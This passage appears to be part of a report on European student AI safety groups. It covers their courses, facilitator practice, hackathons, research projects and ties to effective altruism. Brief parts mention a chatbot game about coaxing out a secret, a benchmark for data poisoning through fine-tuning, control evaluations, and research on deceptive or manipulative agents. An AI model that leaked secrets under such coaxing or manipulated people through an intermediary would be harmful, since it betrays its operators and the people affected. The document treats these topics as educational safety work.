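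The discussion could end on the paper's larger claim that even a finding that passes the test may be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit the network equally well. This problem is harder to fix. A network can contain two separate pathways, either of which can produce the same behaviour alone. If a researcher switches one off, the other still produces the behaviour, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing.

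A student who knew some machine learning could get a lot out of that hour. A philosophy student who accepted the lab's open invitation would have had to learn about layers, probes and p-values during the session. A member of the lab might already have known most of the material.

### Cambridge's answer: a course first

In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post. It was unclear whether people needed technical knowledge to take part. *Engineering Safe AI seminar group* describes a Cambridge seminar series, possibly run by the same group, for which a basic understanding of machine learning was only "helpful". Members had very different backgrounds and, by one organiser's account, large and random gaps in their knowledge.

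Keen newcomers stopped coming because there was nowhere for them to catch up, and the organiser presumed that they felt out of their depth. The most knowledgeable members also got little from the meetings, and how good a meeting was for them depended on who else came. This is a recollection by someone who was promoting the replacement, and it includes no attendance figures. The explanation is still plausible, because a discussion pitched at either newcomers or experienced members will usually lose the other group.

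In November 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the problem with the organisers and offered to put together a structured curriculum. They piloted it for seven weeks between January and March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, split into two cohorts of five. Ngo facilitated one cohort, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, facilitated the other. Choosing group leaders as the first students was shrewd, because the pilot tested the readings while training ten people to teach them.

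Ngo then revised the curriculum, and the organisers opened a second round to everyone. One organiser had expected about 50 applications, but around 260 arrived, perhaps partly because so many people were stuck at home under lockdown. The organisers accepted 168 people, ranked them by knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, and put those of similar standing together in groups of about five. About 120 of them, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The matching deserves as much attention as the syllabus because it addressed the mix of levels that had spoiled the old group, though a small reading group that is open to everyone can't match people this way.

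### Have the continental groups solved the problem?

Zurich comes closest to the Cambridge design. Organisers used the *AI Safety Intro Evening* to present the six-week course that leads on to the paper group. Newcomers who don't want to wait for the next course can attend other events. On the spring 2026 Luma calendar, five paper sessions alternate with seven "AI Futures" evenings, and Zurich AI Safety says its unstructured "Unplugged" meetups require no preparation or experience. The organisers can therefore keep the paper group technical without excluding beginners from the community.

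A course can teach people what researchers mean by alignment or scheming, but a few weeks of discussion won't teach them the statistics behind the salmon paper. This is presumably why the Zurich group also asks for machine learning experience.

In Lausanne, the open reading group and the *AI Safety Fellowship* started within a day of each other, so nobody could have finished the course before the reading group began. Beginners could attend both, but in its first weeks the reading group still had members with different levels of knowledge. This may have been manageable because the group was small enough for a host to stop and explain things.

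AI Safety Amsterdam runs courses but lists no reading group among its activities, so graduates who aren't ready for research have little to go on to besides talks and a weekly lunch. The Danish lab has a reading group but no beginners' course. Its regulars are mostly researchers who share a background, which keeps the experts interested but leaves a visiting philosophy student in the same position as the Cambridge newcomers.

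Registrations for the four Zurich paper sessions described so far ranged from 12 to 23, against 53 for the introductory evening. The drop could reflect people moving from a broad introduction to a specialised group, but it could equally reflect a paper group that drew on separate doctoral students who had never taken the course. None of the groups appears to publish how many course graduates go on to the reading group, or how many first-time visitors come back. Groups could collect both figures with a sign-in sheet that included a question about whether attendees had taken the course.

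## Introductory courses taught in local cohorts

A cohort in an introductory course usually has four to ten people and a facilitator, who leads the weekly discussion. The groups in Zurich, Groningen, Lausanne and Amsterdam all took their readings from BlueDot Impact, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) or the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The groups themselves find the students, rooms and facilitators.

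### From the first advertisement to the certificate

Organisers start advertising about a month before the first session. For a course that began on 26 January 2026, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) asked local groups to sign up by 28 December and students to apply by 14 January. It told local organisers to expect two to ten hours of outreach a week until then.

An introductory evening lets undecided students find out whether the subject interests them before they commit to a course. The Zurich organisers planned an hour and a half for their *AI Safety Intro Evening*, covering current problems, what researchers are doing about them, how concerned people should be and what the course includes. A student who finds this dull has spent only one evening on it. If the same student had joined a cohort of six and quit after a week, the other five would have had one fewer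 person to discuss the material with for the rest of the course.

In *Introducing a brand-new course*, AISIG's organisers in Groningen told students that they select applicants for commitment and a range of perspectives. The group can't be very selective, since by its own count a little over 40 students had taken its earlier course in two years.

Organisers then sort the successful applicants into cohorts. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes a plan to match people by prior knowledge, as in the second Cambridge round. AIS Collab Germany, which coordinated courses for German participants from 2023, recommends asking everyone at the start when they are free and forming groups around shared slots. A small local group can rarely match people by both knowledge and availability. If 24 people apply, half of them beginners, and each half splits evenly between three evenings,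 sorting by both criteria produces six groups of four. Each group needs its own facilitator and shrinks to three when someone is ill.

Students read between meetings and often write short answers to exercises. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, they spend two to three hours a week on this preparation and another two in discussion. Participants in two German rounds reported preparing for about 135 and 145 minutes a week. However, only 18 people answered the survey in one round and about eight in the other, and they were probably among the more diligent participants.

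Many courses end with a project, such as a short piece of research, which students often do over four extra weeks. The project is usually optional, and few people do one. The German organisers received fewer than five projects in one round and two in the next.

According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, providers commonly award a certificate to people who attend at least 80% of the sessions, do the reading, join the discussion and submit a project or equivalent. A student can therefore miss one meeting of an eight-session course but none of a four-session course. CeSIA offers local groups certificates that carry its own name. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026* doesn't allow student groups to issue certificates for the BlueDot course itself, but they may freely copy and adapt the materials and certify that someone finished the group's own course "based on" BlueDot's curriculum.

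### What facilitators do, and where groups find them

Facilitators do much of their work before a session. In a guide on the BlueDot Impact blog, Chris, a doctor who has led many of its discussions, advises sending a reminder two days ahead and asking which exercise each person is preparing, so that they don't all bring the same one. Chris also writes out answers to the exercises beforehand, because having a worked answer makes it much easier to challenge a weak one.

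During the session, the facilitator mostly manages who speaks. Chris lets a speaker run for a minute or two and then raises a hand, which means "finish within two sentences or 30 seconds". If that fails, Chris summarises the point and passes to someone else. This would seem rude without warning, so Chris explains the procedure in the first session.

Chris used to let unprepared students listen in silence, but found that they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time too. Chris now asks them to move to another session, which is possible because BlueDot runs many groups in parallel. A student organiser with only one cohort would have to send them home.

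Facilitators can practise for these situations. *Group discussion facilitator training guide* describes an organiser's training for about 100 facilitators of online effective altruism programmes. Trainees spent half the main session role-playing, with one moderating while the others played difficult participants. Of the 82 people who answered a question about the most valuable part, 80 chose the role-play, but nobody measured whether their discussions improved. The organiser also collected tips from experienced facilitators, such as asking for a reason someone might disagree when everyone agrees, and asking people to define any jargon they use.

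Student groups recruit facilitators who already know the material, often former participants. AI Safety Amsterdam invited participants and facilitators to its courses in the same call. BlueDot puts its facilitator training and session documents online for anyone to use, but it won't train a local group's facilitators itself. It also invites groups with especially talented participants to apply for grants for a venue, snacks or a stipend.

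In *Facilitate the AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, the Center for AI Safety offered $1,500 for leading one online group in the round that began in November 2025, and $500 for each extra group. It estimated the work at five hours a week for 12 weeks, which comes to about $25 an hour. Applicants needed significant experience of AI safety, which could come from a student group, and had to pass a half-hour interview. A good student facilitator in Groningen could therefore volunteer locally or be paid to teach the same textbook online.

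### One week: AI evaluations

The fifth chapter of CeSIA's textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, covers evaluations, which are tests of AI systems. Students learn to distinguish three kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working malware. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do by default, since a model that can write malware may nearly always refuse to. In a control evaluation, researchers assume the model is trying to cause harm and test whether their safeguards would stop it.

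*Week 5*, a facilitator's plan that matches this chapter, begins a 90-minute meeting with ten minutes for people to arrive and briefly say how their day was and whether they have a goal for the session, such as speaking more or less. The facilitator then spends two minutes on last week's feedback and what the group will try differently, and three minutes on the learning goals.

The students then spend three minutes writing down questions about the reading and 12 minutes answering them together. The plan encourages "dumb questions", and a student who mixed up capability and propensity can sort it out here, before the argument starts.

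The next half-hour is for debate. Students add their own claims to a prepared list, and everyone records a position before discussion starts, so that quieter people are less likely to adopt the first speaker's view. If everyone agrees on a claim, the group moves on. One claim is that independent evaluators should have mandatory access to frontier models. Another is that standard tests could make AI less safe because developers would find them easier to game. A student might support this by pointing out that a company can train a model to pass a known test without fixing the behaviour the test was meant to detect. Someone else could reply that without standard tests each company would choose its own, and nobody could compare the results.

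For the next 25 minutes, the students play Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret. In the last five minutes, everyone names something they learned and one thing they will do next, with a time, a place and a first step. The facilitator also hands out a feedback form.

The plan is good, but a facilitator has to read it first. If the group tried all nine prepared claims, each would get less than three minutes. A note apparently left over from another week describes the claims as questions about governance, and the heading "AI Model Registries" appears above a claim about something else.

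Other sessions depend more on imagination. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, a set of activities from March 2024 that BlueDot has since replaced, includes a scenario in which a fictional company will release an extremely capable AI in 24 hours and nobody outside the company knows except the cohort. Students think alone for eight minutes, then have 12 minutes to agree on a plan. The facilitator then announces that North Korea has stolen the model, and the students have to respond. In another activity, each student teaches a partner about a real case of misalignment without notes, and the partner then explains it to the whole cohort.

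### The curricula in use

| Curriculum | Main content | Length | Background expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, technical | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations, control, oversight | 30 hours over six weeks or six days | Basics of how language models learn |
| BlueDot, governance | Policy proposals, races between developers, concentration of power | About 40 hours over six weeks or six days | Some familiarity with AI helps |
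| *AI Safety Atlas* | Nine chapters, from AI capabilities and risks to governance and interpretability | Usually eight weeks; four in winter 2026 | Varies by course |
| *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | Risks, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, governance | Seven weeks plus an optional refresher, then a four-week project (2025–26) | None |

BlueDot Impact's students read texts by many writers. One part of *Unit 1*, which opens the technical course, has six texts to cover in 1 hour 50 minutes and four optional ones. BlueDot can swap in a new article when the field changes, but beginners have to cope with writers who use the same words differently. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is instead a single textbook in which later chapters build on earlier ones. Its students get consistent definitions but see most of the debates from one team's perspective.

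The *Atlas* is also the most flexible of these texts. Lecturers at two of France's écoles normales supérieures used it for a master's course of seven two-hour sessions and a project, and AI Safety Gothenburg tried early versions in programmes of 12 and 8 weeks. The German organisers were less satisfied with an early version, and after their 2023 and 2024 rounds they recommended stable materials such as BlueDot's until the textbook had matured.

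Participants in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* spend four to five hours preparing for each two-hour discussion, the heaviest weekly load of any course here. They cover the current state of the field, then policy proposals, then disputes such as whether anyone should slow frontier development, and finally their own careers. An outline of the course in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* marks three of the five disputes as work in progress. The course takes 40 hours in total, about the same as an earlier version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, which took about five hours a week for eight weeks before a four-week project. The newer course takes fewer weeks, which may suit a professional taking a week off better than a student with other classes.

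BlueDot warns that the governance course draws heavily on American examples. It also covers the European Union, but a law student in Groningen would probably want more on EU law. AIS Collab Germany planned to add readings on Germany and the EU for this reason.

The Center for AI Safety wrote its textbook for people outside computer science. Its *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* proposes tools from other fields, such as game theory to explain why companies might race each other even when all of them would prefer to slow down. In 2024, the Center's online course had nine weeks of discussion before the project, but it has since become shorter. The textbook is free online (Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, 2024), and Coursera now has an abridged version in three modules, which someone who only wants the information could take alone.

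*AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is probably the easiest for a mixed group of students to start with. The BlueDot technical course suits people who already know how a neural network learns and are thinking about research.

### Four local designs

Zurich's organisers offered AGI Safety Fundamentals in six weeks, instead of the original eight weeks of readings and a project. The shorter course is easier to finish before exams and leaves part of the semester for the group's paper discussions. But the organisers presumably had to drop or merge about two weeks of material, and either choice weakens a course that moves from arguments about risk to technical solutions. If they cut the arguments, students may learn the solutions without being convinced of the risk.

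In Groningen, AISIG's *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened* advertised two eight-week courses at about four hours a week, with a project, a free book and a certificate. The advertisement has no year, but it followed a talk with OpenAI on 27 September, so it probably dates from 2023. For 2024–25 the group switched to the Center for AI Safety's textbook because it wanted to cover misuse, accidents and people's growing dependence on AI as well as loss of control.

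AISIG kept separate technical and governance cohorts after the change, and students could choose either. The technical cohort had extra sessions on topics such as adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to make it fail. The governance cohort spent more time on real regulatory cases. The weekly load rose to between four and six hours, which is a lot for a course that gives no credit. The split means that a group that had been teaching about 20 people a year needs facilitators for two subjects. It also keeps law students and programmers, who might have learned from each other, apart for most of the course.

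The Lausanne *AI Safety Fellowship* had by far the lightest workload. Participants met four times for 90 minutes, so the course took six hours, a fifth as long as BlueDot's technical course. Free dinner let them come straight from class at 18:30. They did the reading during the meetings, which left only 50 minutes of each for discussion but solved the problem of unprepared participants, which Chris struggled with.

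The Lausanne course's short length limited its breadth. Over four weeks, participants covered why alignment differs from ordinary debugging, how models exploit badly specified goals, how a model might learn goals its developers didn't intend, and how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The programme had no week for governance, evaluations or interpretability, although each has its own chapter in the *Atlas*, the core text. The 2 hours 40 minutes of total reading left little room for them. The course was short partly because the organisers assumed that participants already understood training loops and reward functions. Anyone who missed one evening missed a quarter of the course. It seems well designed as a first introduction for engineering students, but somebody who finished it would still have much introductory material left to learn.

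Amsterdam's organisers adopted both of BlueDot's courses, apparently for spring 2026, and supplied the facilitators. This meant they did not have to write a syllabus or update it themselves. If they kept BlueDot's pace, their participants had the most reading of the four groups. BlueDot also teaches these courses online for free, with facilitators who work in the field, so the group competes with it. Amsterdam can offer in-person meetings with people who study nearby and may still be around next semester. This is an advantage for a group that needs new organisers, but perhaps a smaller one for a student who mainly wants expert answers.

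### AI Safety Collab

A small group may have a few interested students but nobody with time to process applications. AI Safety Collab, a programme of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), does this for many groups at once. For the winter 2026 round, its central team handled applications, scheduling and the Slack workspace, trained the facilitators and wrote templates for advertising. Local organisers spread the application form, suggested facilitators, held in-person meetups if they wanted to and stayed in touch with keen participants afterwards. ENAIS expected organisers to spend up to three hours a week once the course had started, depending on whether they facilitated.

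Collab has become more uniform. In January 2025, *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025) proposed a choice of three curricula: BlueDot's, the *Atlas* or the Center for AI Safety's. For the round from 4 August to 27 October 2025, ENAIS offered eight weeks of discussion and an optional four-week project, with the *Atlas* for the technical track and BlueDot's readings for governance. Local organisers still copied an application template and produced their own publicity. If they paid for advertisements, a service called Amplify could run them. The winter 2026 course used only the *Atlas* and was shorter, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion.

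The change makes administrative sense. Every additional track divides the applicants into smaller pools, which makes it harder to find enough people who are free at the same time. Groups also tend to want exceptions, such as their own facilitators or translated readings, and each one means more messages between the local organiser and the central team. A group with an experienced organiser and a room may find it quicker to run the course alone.

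Facilitators in the winter 2026 round were unpaid. When someone asked about pay under the announcement, ENAIS replied on 1 January that it could not afford it "due to funding constraints". Using volunteers is reasonable in a programme where peers teach peers, but the Center for AI Safety was paying facilitators that winter.

The introductory course may no longer be running. Collab's page now promotes the Better Futures Fellowship, on how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives. The page gives totals for 11 earlier rounds of AI safety courses: 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators. The fellowship is scheduled for 31 August to 1 November 2026 and follows Collab's usual format of online discussion followed by a project. However, ENAIS (2026) told applicants in *Applications Open* that it was "not an introductory AI-safety course" and that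 they should already have relevant background.

CeSIA still lists Collab's introductory course as active, but the entry looks out of date because it describes the eight-week format that ENAIS had already dropped by winter. The last introductory round with known dates ended on 1 March 2026. ENAIS may still announce another, since it opened sign-ups for the previous winter's course as late as 19 December. Until it does, a new group would be wise to plan to use the *Atlas* or BlueDot's materials directly.

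### How local is a cohort that meets online?

Most cohorts of Collab, the German programme, have met online rather than locally. The winter 2023 round had about ten online groups and two to four in-person groups, and the summer 2024 round had eight online and one in person. For 2025, Evander H. and colleagues planned local groups only "where possible".

The German organisers' list of where participants lived in the 2025 round helps to explain this. Of 234 participants worldwide, 32 lived in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, five each in Amsterdam and Budapest, and four in Oslo. Collab aimed for groups of five to ten. The five people in Amsterdam could have formed a cohort only if they had all chosen the same track and been free on the same evening, and the group would have been too small if anyone had dropped out. Even in Berlin, the split between two tracks and a few timetable clashes could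 easily have prevented a full group.

One spring, AI Safety Gothenburg advertised two courses that more than 20 groups around the world were hosting together. A student could therefore sign up through the local group and spend eight weeks talking to people in other countries. The invitation didn't promise that anyone else from Gothenburg would be in their discussion group.

A large online pool can help students find a cohort at the right level on an evening they have free, and it is open to people in towns without a group. The local group benefits less, because its organisers may never see a participant think through an argument and so have little to go on when they look for next year's facilitators. In summer 2025 ENAIS asked organisers to meet engaged participants one-to-one after the course, which helps, but by then the two may be meeting for the first time. An organiser with only five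 applicants might do better to teach them in person, as Lausanne did, by booking a room for four evenings and ordering dinner.

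## Hackathons, workshops and student research projects

Few people on the German introductory courses did the optional project at the end, and many student groups offer practical work separately. A workshop takes about an evening and teaches one technique. A hackathon takes a weekend, and each team submits a short report. A supervised project lasts months and may lead to a paper.

AI Safety Gothenburg runs workshops that serve as crash courses on technical concepts. A group without a teacher can work through a written tutorial. One example, from LessWrong's *Alignment Jam*, a list of posts that came out of hackathons, shows how to examine the inside of a language model in 50 lines of code or fewer. Students who want training that lasts longer than an evening usually have to look beyond their local group. Johannes Taraz, who finished a master's degree at Delft in 2025, attended the AI safety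 bootcamp ML4Good that year. In 2026 Taraz took part in ARENA, a programme that trains research engineers, and began a doctorate in AI safety. It is unclear whether the Delft group had any part in this.

### How a local hackathon site works

The hackathons in Lausanne, Delft and Saarbrücken have mostly been local sites for worldwide events run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Apart sets the theme, often with a partner, and provides speakers, starter material, judges and prizes. The student group finds a room, recruits participants, helps them form teams and provides food. A group can therefore host a research competition even if none of its members are qualified to judge the entries.

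*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* gives unusually full accounts for a hackathon site in Colombia. The organiser, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, had six weeks to prepare. On the first day 33 people came, and 25 of them submitted a report. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, nearly half of it for food, and Apart paid most of the total. A European group with a free university room could probably spend less, but the figure leaves out the organiser's unpaid time, which the organiser considered the real limit on what the group could do.

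EA Lausanne hosted the forecasting hackathon at EPFL in autumn 2025. Participants registered both with the local organisers and with Apart, and the second registration gave each team access to $400 of cloud computing. (AI Safety Saarland had the same arrangement three weeks later, and anyone who skipped the second form could not win a prize.) The Lausanne organisers then emailed participants to form teams. On Friday evening, participants heard a talk by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and started work. Mentors helped over the weekend, and each team had to submit a report by 19:00 on Sunday. Teams could add their code, a short video and an appendix of the prompts they had given AI tools.

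Judges then read the reports. For a biosecurity hackathon in April 2026, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues planned to have more than 40 judges score entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity (*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, 2026). Before publishing any entry, the organisers would also check it for information that could help someone cause harm. Apart invites the strongest teams to continue in its four-to-six-week "Studio" and then in a fellowship of four to six months.

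A single hackathon site usually produces only a few of the entries. Students at the Paris coding school 42 hosted a site for an event with more than 350 participants worldwide, and their teams submitted five projects, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*.

### Lausanne and Delft

The interpretability hackathon, Lausanne AI Alignment's *AI safety Hackathon*, was the easiest of Lausanne's three to join. Its hosts promised starter templates so that teams could spend their time on research, and they welcomed people who only wanted to drop in for four hours and help. The judging criteria included novelty, generality and reproducibility. These are hard to meet together in 48 hours, because a team that finds something odd in one model has little time left to look for it in another.

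Lausanne AI Alignment offered participants in the multi-agent hackathon a chance to co-author a large report by the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anyone whose demonstration of a multi-agent failure fitted into the report would be listed alongside more than 35 researchers from universities and DeepMind. Lewis Hammond of the foundation opened the event with Esben Kran, Apart's former chief executive, and returned on both afternoons to discuss projects with the teams. That is a lot of contact with a senior researcher for a student in a city without a frontier lab. The offer of co-authorship encouraged teams to look for one striking failure instead of measuring how often it happens.

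Apart Research later reported that results from the hackathon had gone into the foundation's report, but it is unclear whether any came from Lausanne. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists the Lausanne host, Romain Graux, as a co-author of a 2023 workshop paper on AI agents that manipulate a target through an intermediary. The paper's subject is similar to the hackathon's, but the paper may not have come from the event.

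The forecasting hackathon accepted the broadest range of entries. *AI Incident Forecasting* describes the winning entry, chosen from more than 35 at what was apparently the same worldwide event. The team fitted statistical models to a database of AI incidents and predicted that incidents could increase six- to elevenfold within five years. This is respectable work for a weekend, but such a database grows when more people report incidents as well as when more incidents happen, and separating the two effects would take much longer.

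Jan Wehner told Delta that one of the Delft group's two early hackathons was about testing whether AI systems are safe to deploy. Participants had to think of a test and build it, so that they had something usable by the end. This was evidently the local site of Apart's AI testing hackathon of 16–18 December 2022, since *Join the AI testing hackathon* named Delft as a site, along with the École normale supérieure in Paris and Aarhus University. Apart Research's *Results from the AI testing hackathon* (2023) reported that 63 people signed up across all sites and 34 of them submitted 11 entries. The organisers withheld one entry because they thought its contents could be dangerous.

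A later event on the Delft campus also had a commercial purpose. Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in people before they have founded a start-up, planned it with Apart and TU Delft for 40 engineers, researchers and students. The company's invitation, *AI Safety Hackathon*, warned of catastrophic failures of advanced AI and mentioned "billion-dollar markets". Teams had two days in November to write a business proposal, build a prototype and pitch both to a jury. The jurors were a DeepMind safety researcher, a policy expert from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, an investor from Entrepreneur First, and Kran.

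The prize didn't fit the task very well. Winners became eligible for three to six months of mentoring from Apart, with help writing academic papers and money for conference fees. This might have been of no use to a team with a marketable product, and a team with a good research idea but no customers could have lost. The schedule was better designed, because participants formed teams and chose subjects during the week before and had the whole weekend for building.

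### One entry from Delft: "This Is Fine(-tuning)"

Wehner also took part in the testing hackathon, in a team with Joep Storm, Tijmen van Graft and Jaouad Hidayat. They wanted to know how well a language model withstands bad data. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If a model keeps learning from what people give it, someone could deliberately supply wrong answers.

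The team proposed a benchmark, *This Is Fine(-tuning)*, to measure how much fine-tuning on bad data damages a model. It uses existing tasks, including arithmetic, judging how closely two phrases are related and spotting errors in translations. The tester fine-tunes the model on wrong examples of a task, such as sums with incorrect answers, records how its performance falls as training continues, and repeats this with different proportions of wrong examples. A robust model should get worse slowly and tolerate a larger share of bad data.

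The team's summary explains this method but gives no measurements, so no result is publicly available. The judges gave the entry an honourable mention. They found the approach interesting but suspected that each new task would need its own benchmark.

A reader raised a more serious objection under Apart Research's announcement. The benchmark measures how fast a model learns from fine-tuning, and slower learning earns a better score. A model that answers "42" to every question and can't learn anything else would therefore get the best possible score for robustness while being useless, because wrong examples can't make it any worse. The reader suggested fine-tuning the model once on wrong examples and once on correct ones, then comparing how much it learns from each. A good model would learn a lot from the correct examples and little from the wrong ones, while the "42" model would learn nothing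 from either. The reader doubted that any current model could do well on this test, because nobody had a way to make a model filter out bad data itself.

I think this objection succeeds against the benchmark as the team described it.

A milder version of the "42" problem also came up in later research. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), on protecting models from people who fine-tune them for harmful purposes, treats resistance to harmful training and the ability to learn harmless things as separate requirements. In a small demonstration, a defence blocked the harmful training and left the model's existing abilities intact, but the model could no longer be trained for other purposes.

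No one appears to have developed the Delft benchmark further, but its first-named author, Jan Wehner, stayed in the field. According to *Jan Wehner*, a page from the AI policy institute IAPS, he did doctoral research on the safety and interpretability of language models at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and then held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He now works on the security of frontier AI at IAPS. Little of this can be credited to the hackathon, because Wehner founded the Delft group and also took part in two longer research programmes as a student.

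### Projects that last for months

A supervisor might have spotted the flaw in the Delft benchmark in the first week, leaving the team time to fix it. Groups in Amsterdam and Groningen have tried to provide that kind of guidance.

In Amsterdam, the research has centred on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers by reverse-engineering its internal parts. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation, instead of studying only the network's inputs and outputs.

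Students can do this without much computing power because someone else has already trained the model, which is the most expensive step. A student can download a small open model such as GPT-2, released in 2019, and run it on an ordinary laptop. The student gives the model a sentence, records the numbers inside it, switches off one part and checks whether the answer changes. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries, including one on trying to make GPT-2 "dream". Small models also need less computing power for checks like the dead salmon paper's comparison with random networks. However, a circuit in GPT-2 may not exist in the far larger models people now use.

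AI Safety Amsterdam's small team of master's students does this work. The group also supervises theses, which make it easier to fit in a long project because students have to write one anyway and their degree already sets aside months for it. Students also have an examiner who will ask about missing controls. But each thesis needs a supervisor who knows the subject, and the group's research hub has only one such supervisor.

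Groningen's research and discussion groups, which started in mid-November 2024, required less commitment. AISIG wanted them to produce something usable, from a blog post to a joint publication, and planned for some groups to focus on reading and others on projects. Mentors would include doctoral researchers and professionals. Even with no breaks for holidays or exams, meeting for two hours a fortnight adds up to only about 30 hours between mid-November and mid-June, less than a hackathon allows in one weekend. A group could produce research on this schedule only if members did most of the work between meetings. Unlike hackathon participants, however, members who discover a mistake have two weeks to think about it and plan a better experiment.

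### Is a weekend too short?

*Join the interpretability research hackathon* reports that participants in an early Apart event worked for 17 hours on average, though a few spent only a few hours on their projects. One participant won a prize while also attending a retreat. The organisers mentioned this to encourage busy people, but it also suggests that an entry could do well without much work, which is a possible criticism of hackathons.

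Much of research consists of finding out that a first result was wrong. A hackathon team that gets an exciting result on Sunday afternoon has to write it up without time to test whether a random network would produce the same one. The deadline therefore encourages participants to report unchecked results, a habit that a supervisor would later have to correct. Participants also get little practice in choosing a question, because the organisers pick the theme and often suggest projects.

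EffiSciences held its hackathon at the end of a university course on AI safety in Paris, so participants already knew the basic ideas. EffiSciences' *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon* reports 28 projects by 44 people in two days. One student took a recent method for finding interpretable features in language models and adapted it to vision models. Extending a published method suits a weekend project because other people have already considered much of what could go wrong.

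Defenders reply that a hackathon is mainly a cheap way to find out whether someone likes research and might be good at it. Apart Research put the cost of a new hackathon for more than 300 people at about $12,500, or roughly $40 each, against $5,000 for a place in its fellowship. By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part and submitted 485 reports, while Apart's 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers. Apart describes the steep drop in numbers as intentional, because it wants to spend most on people who have already shown promise. These figures come from a funding appeal, but the basic reasoning is sound, because a student who dislikes the work finds out in a weekend rather than a year.

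Apart hopes to find people like Cam Tice. In *Finding Deception in Language Models*, Tice, then a recent biology graduate, described leading an AI safety project for the first time and being surprised by how much a team could do in about 40 hours. Tice later founded Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation. Apart chose to publicise this case, and nobody knows how many similar graduates would have entered the field anyway.

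A hackathon can also be a misleading test of whether research suits a student. It favours people who work fast, speak up in a new team and have a free weekend. A careful student who needs a month to understand a problem may wrongly conclude that research isn't for them. AI tools now write much of the code, so a polished prototype is weaker evidence of technical skill than it was in 2022. Judges can learn more by asking what would make the result false. Daniel Hernández, who mentored at a site in Guadalajara in June 2026, told AI Safety México that newcomers there could identify where their solutions failed and what they had assumed. If that is typical, students can learn more in a weekend than the critics think.

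How useful this test is to a student group depends on how the organisers follow up on the result. The Bogotá organiser followed up with one-to-one conversations, a picnic and course suggestions, but no volunteer had time to support the people who wanted to keep working. A group in Lausanne or Delft that can run only one hackathon a year would do well to find a supervisor for the best team before scheduling the event.

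## Ties to effective altruism chapters and funders

In several continental cities, an effective altruism chapter supplied some of the rooms, money and volunteers that an AI safety student group needs. Some groups have much closer ties to the movement than others. One may be a committee of its local chapter, while another is only listed on the movement's website.

### From committee to forum entry

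The group in Lausanne has the closest tie to an EA chapter. In March 2024, Safe AI Lausanne signed *AI Horizons*, the invitation to its panel with EPFL professors, as "an EPFL student association and commission of EA Lausanne". A commission is a committee within a larger association, so the AI safety students formally belonged to the city's EA chapter. They were open about this, and the university's calendar entry, EPFL's *AI Horizons* (2024), used the same words. By autumn 2025, EA Lausanne was presenting AI safety events under its own name, including the forecasting hackathon at EPFL, whose invitation didn't explain effective altruism.

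Effective Altruism Eindhoven, a student group at the technical university, mentions an AI safety subgroup alongside its fortnightly meetups. It taught AI Safety Fundamentals in person and sent students who preferred policy to the governance version, which EA Tilburg ran. Both cities now have an AI safety group with its own name. The Tilburg group still focuses on governance, which may be due as much to this earlier split as to the university's strength in law. The founders of both groups probably came from the chapters, but neither group appears to name them.

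National organisations can also help. At the end of 2021 the Netherlands had one EA university group, in Rotterdam. EA Netherlands, the national body, set out to start one at every Dutch university, and within half a year it had ten more under way, three of which were still being planned. Its staff looked for one or two students in each city who already knew the movement's ideas. They gave the founders €750 and helped them put up posters, hold an introductory evening and run a four-week course. Staff then prepared the groups for a programme that offers new groups a mentor and a stipend, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main support organisation.

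The Dutch student groups were general EA groups. The organisers cut much of the material on the long-term future, where such courses usually cover AI, to fit the course into four weeks. Still, all nine Dutch cities with an AI safety group in the 2026 directory had an EA student group, or plans for one, by spring 2022. This overlap is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because EA Netherlands was aiming at all the universities, and almost any later student movement would have appeared in the same places. However, most people who founded an AI safety group in those cities did have an EA chapter nearby to ask for help.

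EA Netherlands co-hosted the launch of the Dutch Network for AI Safety, an evening event for which 37 people had registered. BlueDot Impact advised newcomers to take its free course on the future of AI beforehand. Attendees needed no prior knowledge of effective altruism.

Some AI safety groups have had little in common with effective altruism chapters except a funder. Others, such as the one in Würzburg, are connected to the movement only through a listing on its discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum. A listing might contain a one-sentence purpose, contact details and some events, as the one for AI Safety Sydney in Australia does. This shows that the organisers wanted the forum's readers to find them, but not who started the group or who pays for it.

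### Which ties Amsterdam has

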